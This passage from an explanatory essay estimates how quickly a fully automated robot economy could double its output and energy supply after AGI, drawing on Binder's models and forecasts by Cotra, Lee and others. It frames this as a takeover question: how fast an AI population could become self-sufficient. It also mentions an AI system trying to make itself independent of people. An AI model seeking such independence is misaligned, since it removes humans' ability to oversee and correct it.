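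A small example with mostly invented numbers shows why machines could expand their own hardware so much faster than today's economy grows. Suppose 100 machines make 60 machines' worth of goods a year. People consume four-fifths of this, as they do now, which leaves 12. If nine of those replace worn-out machines, only three are added, and the economy takes about 23 years to double. If people consumed nothing, 51 would be added, and the economy would double in about 16 months. Reinvesting that much would be pointless today because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines, but robots would remove that limit.

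Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

He also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. The economy couldn't double that fast, because each new robot also needs a share of the smelters and power stations that supply it, and those take longer to pay for themselves. Energy also limits growth. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, the supply of solar power could not double in less than about eight months, even if all the output went into making more panels.

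Today's economy is also a poor starting point because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from Binder's more technical series, models a shift toward making machines that keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. It tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and the supply is slow to expand.

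| Conditions after full automation | First doubling of energy | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Work around the clock, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, half of output reinvested, half-year delays | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Around the clock, 30 per cent reinvested, one-year delays | 6.7 years | more than 3 years |

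The third row seems the most realistic. If later doublings took as long as the second, energy production would grow tenfold in a little under ten years, about three times as long as a steady one-year doubling would take. Scrapping houses and shops to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

### Where the estimates could fail

Everything in the table assumes full automation, so none of it helps decide between Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented, fairly it seems, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

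Binder finds that making robots and computing ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate. Tasks that machines can't do are a bigger concern. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that the workers would be willing, trained and in the right places. An economy in which machines did 95 per cent of the work could therefore grow enormously without being self-sufficient, because it would still stop if everyone died.

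Materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow the economy only slightly. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

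Permits could cause much longer delays than those in the model, which are a year at most. Planning approval alone can take longer than that for a mine or a power line. Binder thinks regulation would slow the growth but not stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is plausible if governments believe the machines are working for them. If they suspected that an AI system was trying to make itself independent of people, the prospect of wealth would be a much weaker reason to approve its power stations.

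The chip industry is the hardest case to judge from these tables. They treat each industry as an average, and the model of the transition merges the 402 industries into 71. A company that makes a machine essential to every advanced chip is therefore counted only as part of a much larger total. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a similar weakness, that one kind of equipment could hold back everything else if its cost fell slowly. Money could help the company that makes an essential machine expand, but its engineers might still need years to train human or robotic replacements.

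Other assumptions make the estimates too slow. Production methods in 2017 were designed around human workers, but a robot economy wouldn't need car parks, canteens or comfortable temperatures. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers such savings, along with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and older production methods that need more labour, none of which requires a new invention.

### What "quickly" can mean

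Even after full automation, energy production would probably take four or five years to double with known technology, and about a decade to grow tenfold. Growth could be faster if governments treated it as a race and factories ran day and night, or much slower if a few essential suppliers couldn't expand. Reaching full automation could easily take longer than the growth that follows.

An AI population could be self-sufficient without an economy ten times the size of today's. It might need only enough mines, factories and power stations to maintain itself and grow slowly, and people may have built most of those already. If companies had already put robots throughout the supply chain, the time between full automation and self-sufficiency could be short, so Cotra's forecast depends heavily on how eagerly they automate.

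Much faster growth would need new technology. Davidson and Hadshar suggest an upper limit based on animals, which are machines that copy themselves. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. If engineers could make tiny machines that reproduced as fast and could also build everything a modern economy needs, the physical economy might double in days or weeks.

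Animals such as flies and rats show that fast self-copying is possible, but they can't make computer chips. Nobody has built a machine that can both copy itself quickly and make chips. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might develop such technology before ordinary robots are good enough, with people and robots doing the laboratory work. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. Yudkowsky's story of a week-long breakthrough requires both the technology and an extremely short period of testing.
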